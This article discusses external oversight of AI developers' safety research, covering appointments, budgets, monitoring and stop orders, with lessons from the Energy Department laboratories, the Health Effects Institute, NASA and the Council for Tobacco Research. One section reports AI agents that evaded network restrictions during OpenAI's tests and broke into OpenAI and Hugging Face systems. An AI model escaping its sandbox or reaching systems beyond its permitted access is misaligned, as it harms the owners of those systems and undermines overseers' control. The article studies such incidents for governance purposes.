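# External oversight of safety research at AI developers: veto powers, budgets and monitoring

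## What outside bodies would oversee, and why this is proposed

External oversight of safety research means that a person or body outside an AI developer's management holds a defined power over the developer's research into whether its own systems are safe. This overseer could be a regulator, a trust or a contracted research group. Developers are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

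The idea gained ground in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest developers said publicly that month that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to internal systems. These evaluators will be able to observe a developer's work, but whether anyone outside should also be able to make decisions about it is a separate and harder question.

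### Safety research and the decisions that rest on it

Safety research at a developer is work to find, measure and reduce the dangers of its models. Alignment research is meant to make a model pursue the aims its makers intend. Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how it tends to act. Safeguards research develops filters and monitoring to limit the harm a model can do.

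Developers use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, let their own staff use it, or release it. The safety policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, therefore call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Internal use gets the least outside attention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies twice a year, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use, and that testing ended only after staff had used the model widely for a period.

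A finding can delay a product, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave it only to a handful of trusted organisations, according to an AFP report published by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June.

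Many developers have written down in advance how findings should lead to decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a document, usually called a frontier safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do.

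### Who controls the research

By default, a developer's executives oversee its safety research. They appoint the heads of that research, set their budgets and decide which results to publish. They also answer for revenue, so they weigh a finding against the cost of acting on it. That cost can be very large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the computing agreements that Anthropic alone entered in the eleven months to August 2026.

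The frameworks mostly confirm this arrangement. OpenAI's states that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, and the company's board may reverse their decisions. Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who also had to ensure that the safety work received sufficient resources.

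An outside body could take a share of this control at three points.

- **Appointments.** The head of safety research chooses which dangers to look for and how hard to press an unwelcome result. An overseer might approve the choice of that person, or enforce removal for cause, a rule that an office-holder can lose the post only for listed reasons such as misconduct.
- **Budgets.** Safety teams need staff and computing power, which product teams also want. An overseer might guard a ring-fenced budget, meaning resources that management may not move to other uses.
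- **Monitoring.** An overseer might read records, question staff, run its own tests and report what it finds. Developers usually want a redaction right in return, which lets them remove listed kinds of information from a report before publication.

### From advice to a stop order

At each of these points the overseer's authority can be weak or strong.

| Level | What the overseer may do | What management must do |
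|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | Hear it |
| Inspection | See records, systems and staff | Give access and truthful answers |
| Publication | Tell outsiders what it found | Accept disclosure, within any redaction right |
| Veto | Block a decision that management proposes | Drop the proposal or make another |
| Stop order | Halt an activity already under way, such as a training run | Stop, even if it disagrees |

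A veto lets an overseer block a decision but not choose the alternative, so its strength depends on what happens if the overseer and management never agree. If a disputed model stays unreleased by default, the overseer has more bargaining power, but if the release goes ahead after thirty days, management has more.

The levels of oversight can exist separately. In June 2026 the US government stopped a released Anthropic model on national security grounds without having any standing role inside the company. The Future of Life Institute says the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, while NDTV says the government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners and lifted the ban on 30 June. The accounts differ on which model was involved, but in both an outside authority halted a product at short notice.

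An inspector who finds a serious fault and fails to persuade management can then only publish, if the terms of access allow it. Someone with a veto can stop the action without management's agreement. This is why Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or publishing as control. They define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. At most laboratories today, they say, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

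The power to decide also depends on the power to inspect. An overseer that can veto a proposal but not inspect the work has to rely on the proposer's account of the facts, which makes its veto close to a formality. Deciding also brings burdens that inspecting does not. Because blocking a harmless model imposes losses on other people, an overseer with a veto needs accountability, meaning a duty to explain its decisions to someone who can impose consequences. It also needs legitimacy, meaning that those affected accept its right to use the power.

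### The principal-agent problem and three kinds of independence

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and wants partly different things. A homeowner and a builder are in this position, as are the public and the executives of an AI developer. Both the public and the executives want the dangers found and dealt with, but the executives also want to release the product, and only they see the test results. The problem recurs within the company, where researchers who may have bad news to report depend on those executives for pay, promotion and computing power.

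A 2023 forum post, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, gives an example from biology. Laboratories that do more dangerous experiments must meet stricter safety rules, and their leaders generally argue for the lowest safety class they can defend. This example comes from a conversation with one former laboratory worker, so it can't show how common the behavior is. The post is more useful for explaining why well-meaning managers also fail. People are slow to notice facts that would force them to abandon a major plan. Staff who don't know what they would do during a pause fear for their jobs and oppose it, and researchers who disagree with it can leave for a rival.

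An overseer is another agent with its own interests, and it may come to serve those it oversees, which is known as capture. The usual protection is independence, of which there are three kinds.

Technical independence means that the overseer uses its own staff and methods to form its own view of the problem, rather than only rechecking the developer's analysis. Managerial independence means that it chooses what to examine and when, and reports to someone other than the managers whose work it examines. Financial independence means that those managers cannot use its funding to reward or weaken it. A testing firm that depends on the developer's fees can be technically independent without being financially independent. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency, and reports that payment by the developer constrains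 the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### The delay at OpenAI, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests and reached systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. This account comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

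CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The May traffic was therefore evidence of a safety problem, though nobody had yet recognised it as such. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

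An overseer with a veto would probably have made no difference in May, since nobody was proposing a decision that it could have blocked, so the delay does not prove that OpenAI needed one. A stop order could have halted the tests, but only once somebody understood what the traffic meant. During those weeks, there was no person with the access, time and duty to follow up an odd observation. An outside monitor might have filled that role, or might have missed the same signs.

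The later inquiry shows how a developer can limit even a competent outsider. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included many key events but excluded the weeks in which engineers had the evidence and did not yet understand it. Although the two groups put in enough effort to produce 91 pages, they lacked managerial independence because OpenAI had decided what they would examine.

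### What the developers' own frameworks provide

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, carried out the most detailed assessment of how far developers have committed to independent oversight. It dates from December 2025 and was revised in 2026. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. Two researchers divided the first scoring between them, and two more reviewed all the scores.

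Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The results on the criteria closest to independent oversight were as follows.

| Commitment in the framework | Highest score | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| An executive officer for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of twelve at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| External audit or review | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI at 10% |
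| A risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine at 10% or below |
| An oversight body beyond the board | Anthropic, 75% | Ten at 0% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | None above 0% | All twelve at 0% |

The last row, which matters most for an outside monitor, shows that no developer had promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's 75% for external review covers checks on whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures improved safety. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework.

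The scores are based on documents, not observed practice, so a developer with good internal habits scores badly if its document is thin, while one that promises audits scores well even if it then hires weak auditors. Still, the low scores are hard to attribute to a lack of known methods, because a developer that adopted the best governance commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

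The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's own Index that month used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but a separate panel did the grading. The panel still found binding authority and independent oversight weak. It criticised the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before the OpenAI incident became public.

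### The case for outside authority and the case against

The argument for giving outsiders real power is that executives and investors gain from an early release, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on people with no say in it. Voluntary promises do not solve this problem, because a company can rewrite its own promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues also found quieter changes. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind removed the names of three internal councils from its framework. They caution that practice may not have changed with the text. If an outsider holds the power, the developer cannot change the arrangement alone. An overseer with authority over several developers could also ease competitive pressure,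 since a company that stops would know that its rivals face the same rule.

Opponents have four serious replies. One is that oversight slows developers down. Approval takes time even when it is granted, and if only one developer submits to it, its competitors can continue without delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour outside authority, concede that a company pausing alone might lose years of progress and its leading position without making anyone safer. If the careful company falls behind, its safety researchers lose access to the most capable models, which are the ones they most need to study.

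External oversight also increases the risk of leaks. An overseer cannot judge the work without seeing unreleased models, security weaknesses and methods for getting a model to behave dangerously. Each person given this access is another target for thieves and foreign intelligence services.

Outside bodies may also lack expertise, because much of the relevant science does not yet exist and many of the people creating it work for developers. An outsider who applies a fixed threshold to a poorly understood system may block harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

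The fourth reply is that shared authority dilutes responsibility. Management can say that the overseer approved, the overseer can say that management withheld something, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking. Because of this concern, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. For now they ask developers only to publish who holds which power, and they leave an outside body's right to stop work for later contracts and laws.

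The strength of these objections depends on the power in question. An overseer can veto the dismissal of a research head without having access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or delaying a release. All four objections apply to an order to stop a training run, which the overseer may have to give within hours, based on evidence that the developer's own engineers do not yet understand.

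## Research institutions already governed from outside

Governments and companies have put research under outside control since the 1940s, with mixed results. Four American institutions between them cover appointments, budgets, monitoring and the authority to stop work. The Department of Energy approves the leaders of laboratories that contractors run for it. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from both a regulator and the companies it regulates. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA, the US space agency, gave engineers outside the shuttle programme authority over technical standards. The Council for Tobacco Research had an advisory board of outside scientists, but cigarette companies set its budget and their lawyers influenced which projects it paid for.

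### The Department of Energy's laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. Contractors run all but one of them. Some contractors are universities, and others are companies or consortia formed to run a single laboratory. The system began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime atomic bomb laboratories in 1947. The commission's work later passed to the department.

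The Department of Energy's guide to these contracts sets out the founding principles. The commission would choose the objectives, fit the work into the national programme, and control security, safety, personnel administration and spending. The contractor would run the operation, and the commission would recognise it as an established organisation with its own technical and administrative abilities. In return, the contractor accepted that the commission was legally responsible for the programme and so needed full access to information about the contractor's performance. A common shorthand is that the government decides what to do and the contractor decides how to do it.

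Current contracts keep the same division. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, for Berkeley Lab in California, requires the contractor to manage the laboratory and carry out the missions and programmes that the department assigns.

The contractor nominates the laboratory's director, and the department must agree. Contracts list the director and other senior managers as "key personnel". Fermilab's *Conformed Contract through Modification No. 374* (2024), which covers a physics laboratory near Chicago, has one appendix for key personnel and another for the department's plan for measuring performance. Under the department's standard clause, a contractor must give notice, justify the change and get written approval before it removes, replaces or reassigns anyone on the list. However, the contractor may suspend or remove someone immediately if it thinks this is necessary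 to maintain standards of competence, conduct or integrity, as long as it tells the department before or when it acts.

The Department of Energy's veto covers departures as well as appointments. The department can refuse a weak candidate, and it can object when a contractor wants to move a director who has become inconvenient. One of its contracts for nuclear security work puts the clause on replacing key personnel among the terms on price and fee, presumably because a contractor might otherwise win the work with a well-known director and then send that person elsewhere.

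Congress votes the money, mostly by programme, and the department distributes it. A laboratory therefore spends most of its budget on work that federal officials have asked for. Directors can set aside a small share for projects that their own scientists propose, under a scheme called Laboratory Directed Research and Development. Congress caps this share, in recent years at about 6% for most laboratories. The scheme lets researchers follow up some ideas or worries that no sponsor has yet recognised.

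Federal staff in a site office at or near each laboratory administer the contract and watch the work. The department also gives its science laboratories letter grades every year for scientific results and for management, including safety and security. The grades affect how much of the available fee the contractor earns. If the contractor causes substantial harm, or an imminent danger to people or the environment, the federal contracting officer may order it to stop some or all of its work. The contractor cannot claim more time or a higher fee because of the stoppage.

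In July 2004, Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, halted almost all work there after two disks of classified data seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Some activities took months to resume. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created barcodes for them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not establish the full cost of the shutdown. The laboratory estimated it at about $120 million, and federal officials at about $370 million.

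Nanos worked for the contractor, the University of California, so the stop order did not come from an outsider. It still shows how expensive a mistaken stop can be, and how much the expense depends on the scope of the stop. Halting only the groups that handled classified disks or lasers would have cost far less.

In 2003 the US Department of Energy decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition for the first time since the laboratory's founding in 1943. A consortium that included the University of California, the existing contractor, took over in 2006. Replacing the contractor is the department's strongest sanction, and the threat is credible because the buildings, the equipment and most of the staff stay in place.

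Official reviews have complained for years that the department interferes too much. In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies reported on the nuclear weapons laboratories. It found that trust had broken down and that officials supervised individual transactions when they should have been judging results. It wanted to replace the yearly award fees with fixed fees because it thought the award fees drew attention away from the mission. In 2015 another congressional commission, covering all the laboratories, urged the department to go back to deciding what the laboratories should do and to give them more freedom over how to do it. These complaints were mainly about approvals, audits and data requests in daily work, and much less about the department's say over who leads a laboratory.

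### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute dates from 1980, when vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were arguing over the health effects of exhaust. Each had reason to doubt research that the other paid for, so they agreed to fund the institute together. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the EPA typically supplied half of its funds, and 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines supplied the rest.

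An independent board of directors governs the institute, which sets its own research priorities and reaches its own conclusions. An EPA grant record, *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, confirms part of this, stating that the agency awards and manages the institute's overall grant but does not set up or fund the individual projects within it.

The institute also has two scientific committees. The Research Committee develops the research programme and oversees the studies. The Review Committee plays no part in choosing or supervising studies and judges the finished work. Its members can therefore call a study weak without admitting a mistake of their own.

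The hardest test of this design began in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particle pollution (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across). The agency relied partly on two studies that had followed large groups of adults for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. One was Harvard's Six Cities Study, and the other used volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded that the researchers publish their data. The researchers' supporters replied that participants had been promised confidentiality.

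Harvard and the society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it selected. The institute separated the tasks widely:

- Its board appointed an expert panel under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute.
- The panel held a competition to choose the analysts, picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and supervised its work.
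- An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested early on which questions the team should examine.
- A special panel of the Review Committee, which had not supervised the team, assessed the results.
- The original researchers published their comments in the same volume.

Krewski's team worked from 1998 to 2000. It began by checking a sample of the original records and repeating the original calculations. The figures below are relative risks, which compare death rates in the most and least polluted cities. A value of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city.

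| Study | Participants | Original result | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 8,111 adults in six cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 adults in 154 cities, 50 of them with fine-particle data | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The audit found a few errors in how the researchers had coded and included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results. The team could not audit the air quality data behind the Cancer Society study, so it built a new dataset from historical records and found essentially the same results.

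The analysts then tested whether the finding held when they added variables missing from the original studies, such as physical activity and marital status, and used different statistical models. The link between particles and deaths remained, with qualifications. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school. It was weaker when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or included sulfur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, it also weakened substantially when they accounted for the general fall in particle levels during the study, though it remained statistically significant. The review panel cautioned, among other things, that no single study of this kind can establish cause.

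The Health Effects Institute published these results even though they were unwelcome to the industry that provided half its funding. It also published complications that the EPA might have preferred to avoid. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model used in many studies of daily pollution and deaths, including the institute's own National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study. The institute published revised analyses of that study, with commentaries by special panels, alongside revisions of other studies that the EPA had selected.

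The reanalysis did not end the political argument. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, still maintained that the two studies showed only a weak association and that the standards cost at least $70 billion a year with no public health benefit. By then the Health Effects Institute had published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society's volunteers. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), the follow-up confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than researchers had thought. Opponents could still dispute what the evidence meant for policy, but it was much harder to claim that nobody independent had checked it.

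The institute had no power to withdraw the EPA's standard or to block a vehicle from sale. It needed permission from Harvard and the Cancer Society to see the data, and its report came out three years after the controversy began. That pace suits a regulation that will stand for years, but an AI developer may replace a model within months.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

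After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, because budget cuts had left safety staff without enough people, independence or authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but instead found that programme managers were overconfident and tended to rely on layers of regulation when they should have been thinking about the fundamentals of safety. NASA had safety procedures and safety staff, but the staff lacked a secure position from which to contradict the programme.

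The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) therefore recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Spaceflight Now reproduced the text, which gave the new body these tasks among others:

- maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project, and be the only body that could grant a waiver from them
- run the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards
- decide which events counted as anomalies
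- verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs. Graham Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards.

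The power to decide what counts as an anomaly can keep safety objections from arising. Foam had fallen off the tank on many earlier flights, and the programme had come to treat it as a maintenance matter, so there was no safety objection to overrule. OpenAI's engineers were in a similar position with the traffic they noticed in May 2026.

In an internal review of how to apply the board's findings across the agency, NASA accepted that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA (2004) reported that a new Engineering and Safety Center was already providing independent testing, analysis and review. The agency then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers, each responsible for a particular system or technical field.

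Starting in 2006, Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator since 2005, changed this arrangement by moving technical authority into the engineering, safety and medical organisations at NASA's centres. The people who hold it still work outside the programme's chain of command. They can take a dispute with a programme manager up a separate reporting line, and the administrator decides if nobody below can settle it. This falls short of the accident board's proposal, which would have let only one separately funded body waive a standard.

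In June 2006, NASA met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to approve the launch because foam might still break away from part of the external fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the International Space Station. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

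One safe flight cannot show who was right about a small risk. The episode does show that the authority had grown stronger since 2003. Two senior officials stated an objection in a formal meeting, the administrator had to answer it, and the public learned who had made the decision. But still nobody outside NASA's leadership could have stopped the launch.

In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the separation had weakened in the organisation developing NASA's new Moon rocket, its crew capsule and their ground systems. Some officials there held both technical authority and responsibility for the programme. The auditors warned that this exposed them to the cost and schedule pressures the accident board had wanted to shield them from, and recommended that NASA separate the roles. An outsider can easily detect this weakness, because a list of senior staff and their duties shows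 who holds both roles.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954 seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They announced it in hundreds of newspapers under the title "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and a non-profit corporation in 1971. Its stated purposes, according to its certificate of incorporation, were to aid research into tobacco use and health, and to give the public factual information on the subject.

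The council had no laboratories and instead paid scientists at medical schools, hospitals and research institutes. Much of what is known about its formal structure comes from its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, who testified for the tobacco companies when the US government sued them for fraud. His account, in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, is therefore the defence's version.

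McAllister described a division of labour that looks sound on paper. A Scientific Advisory Board of outside researchers rated grant applications, and the scientific director decided, on the board's advice, which projects to fund and how much to give them. The council listed the grants in annual reports and sent copies to the library and dean of every American medical school.

But a board of directors made up of representatives of the cigarette manufacturers sat above the scientists. It set the yearly budget and key employees' salaries. Until 1991 every chairman of the council was a retired tobacco executive. McAllister testified that the directors took no part in choosing grants after he arrived in 1983, and that he knew of only one earlier exception, in 1978, when they authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects were within its legally permitted activities. The lawyers reviewed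 some applications for several years afterwards. McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

From 1966 to 1990 the council also administered money for what it called Special Projects, which bypassed the advisory board's ratings. In setting out the government's case, the Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended which of these projects to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. The government grouped the projects with "witness development", the preparation of scientists who could testify for the industry. A list of fraudulent mailings attached to the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2006) includes a Yale professor's request to the council's lawyer for money to study data suggesting that the clinical effects of cancer were no worse in smokers.

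Evidence from inside the industry supports the government's account. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (*JAMA*, 1995) examined internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson and its parent company. It concluded that scientific merit had played little role in selecting external projects, and that the industry used the results for publicity, to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking and to influence policymakers, sometimes covertly. For example, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that opponents of a smoking control measure in California quoted several recipients of Special Projects money playing down the problems of secondhand smoke, but did not disclose the recipients' ties to the industry.

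The companies argued in their defence that the council did real science. Their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that they had kept their promises to support research throughout the council's existence. A scientist who had received Special Projects money told the Los Angeles Times that the council supported all kinds of work, including some that went against the companies' interests. Both statements may be largely true of the ordinary grants, but good research on one question doesn't rule out selective research on another, and the council's name lent respectability to both.

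Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the defendants had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas that the government alleged. She treated the Special Projects as joint research activity directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. She also found that the lawyers told scientists which research they should and should not undertake, a passage Mooney highlighted in *Seven Days to Go*. In 2009 an appeals court upheld liability for all the defendants except the council and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, both of which had been disbanded, according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009).

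The council's scientists had some authority over which applications deserved money, but none over whether the council would continue to exist. In June 1997 the cigarette makers promised several states to support legislation under which they would dissolve it, and the chairman suspended new grants. In May 1998 the companies settled a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota on terms that also required them to close the council. McAllister, its scientific director, learned of the settlement from the council's lawyers or from the news.

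### What carries over to an AI developer

| | Energy Department laboratories | Health Effects Institute | NASA's technical authority | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Contractor nominates the director; department approves | Independent board governs and appoints expert panels | NASA's own leadership appoints | Company representatives ran the governing board |
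| Budget | Congress and the department, with a small discretionary share | Half from the EPA, half from industry | NASA, outside the programme's control | Member companies, each year |
| Monitoring | Site offices, full access and yearly grades | Separate committee reviews finished studies | Own staff check hazards, waivers and launch readiness | Annual reports; industry lawyers reviewed some applications |
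| Stopping work | Federal contracting officer, in case of danger | No power over products or rules | Officials can object; the administrator decides | Companies could end the funding |
| Result when tested | Department could change the contractor, but reviews found micromanagement | Published findings that its industry funders disliked | Objection heard and overruled; roles later overlapped | Lawyers steered projects; companies closed the council |

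Approval of key personnel would transfer well to AI developers. A developer could agree by contract not to appoint, dismiss or reassign its head of safety research without an outsider's written consent, with the same exception for urgent misconduct that the department allows. But the department has more leverage to enforce its clause because it owns the laboratories, pays for nearly all their work and can find another contractor. Nobody can hand Anthropic's or OpenAI's laboratories to a different operator when the current one performs badly, so making the promise binding would require some other penalty.

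The Health Effects Institute's separation between choosing studies and judging them is also easy to copy, but its funding is harder to reproduce. Joint funding worked because the two sides had opposing interests, and each could expect the other to object if the institute favoured one of them. AI developers compete with one another but share an interest in light oversight, so government or another independent source would have to supply a substantial part of an AI institute's money.

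NASA's version needs some adaptation for AI developers. The shuttle programme had detailed engineering standards, so sole authority to grant waivers was a considerable power. AI developers have few agreed technical standards, but most have a frontier safety framework, and an overseer could hold the sole right to grant exceptions to it. That right would also have to cover amendments, since a company refused an exception could otherwise rewrite the rule. The power to classify anomalies would also help, if the overseer sees raw incident reports before managers sort them.

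In the tobacco case, someone who read only the minutes of the council's Scientific Advisory Board could have concluded that scientists chose the research. A full list of payments would have shown that lawyers arranged some of them. An overseer at an AI developer therefore needs a full list of safety studies and who commissioned them, whether that was the research division, the legal department or the policy team.

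The power to stop work transfers least well to AI developers, because their rivals would carry on working. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after the Columbia disaster, and no competitor took over its missions. Los Alamos could halt for months without losing customers. Some private firms do accept permanent outside supervision, with examiners at banks and resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but their competitors are bound by the same rules.

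Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is only a claim, and that counting how many decisions changed after a challenge reveals more than counting stops. By that measure, NASA's officials failed in June 2006, although they had a formal right to object. A developer could rehearse a short halt under observation at modest cost. The rehearsal would at least show whether the order reaches the people who run the machines, but not whether executives would obey it during a close race. Control over appointments and budgets depends much less on what competitors do, because a rival gains little when a developer needs permission to dismiss its head of safety research.

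## Getting the developer's consent and making it binding

An outside body can gain power over a private company's research if the company agrees to it, or if a legislature or court imposes it. Most oversight of AI developers so far is based on agreement, and some agreements are much easier to abandon than others. The table lists six legal bases for oversight, starting with the one a developer can undo most easily.

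| Legal basis | Who can enforce it | Who can change or end it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody directly, though a regulator may sue if it misled people | The developer alone | Reputation, and possibly penalties for deception |
| Contract | The parties who signed | The parties together, or either one when the term ends | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
| Corporate charter or trust | Directors, trustees and some shareholders | Board and shareholders, plus anyone whose consent the charter requires | A court can set the decision aside |
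| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Both sides together | A lawsuit by the state |
| Statute | The regulator or attorney general it names | The legislature | Fines and, under some laws, withdrawal of a model |
| Court order | The court, usually at the winning side's request | The court, or a higher one on appeal | Further penalties and contempt of court |

The order is approximate, since a contract with a heavy financial penalty may restrain a company more than a statute with small fines.

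### Public pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. In the essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Nobody outside the two companies can enforce these promises. An evaluator gets a legal right of access only when a developer signs a contract with it.

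Later that month the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and engage an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to have an independent committee of its board receive all the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

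If the companies keep these promises, they will have the board-level risk committee that SaferAI's researchers found missing from most safety frameworks. The auditor's position is weaker, because none of the four commitments, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, lets it publish its findings or stop anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, which leaves each company free to choose a lenient one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it has no legal force.

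A pledge can still create legal risk if it misleads people. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that describes safeguards it does not use may be breaking the law. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on this argument. But the same rule gives company lawyers a reason to replace specific promises with vague ones, which are harder to disprove.

### Three panels that companies could end

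Google, DeepMind and the police equipment maker Axon all set up outside panels on the ethics of their technology, but none had a legal right to continue.

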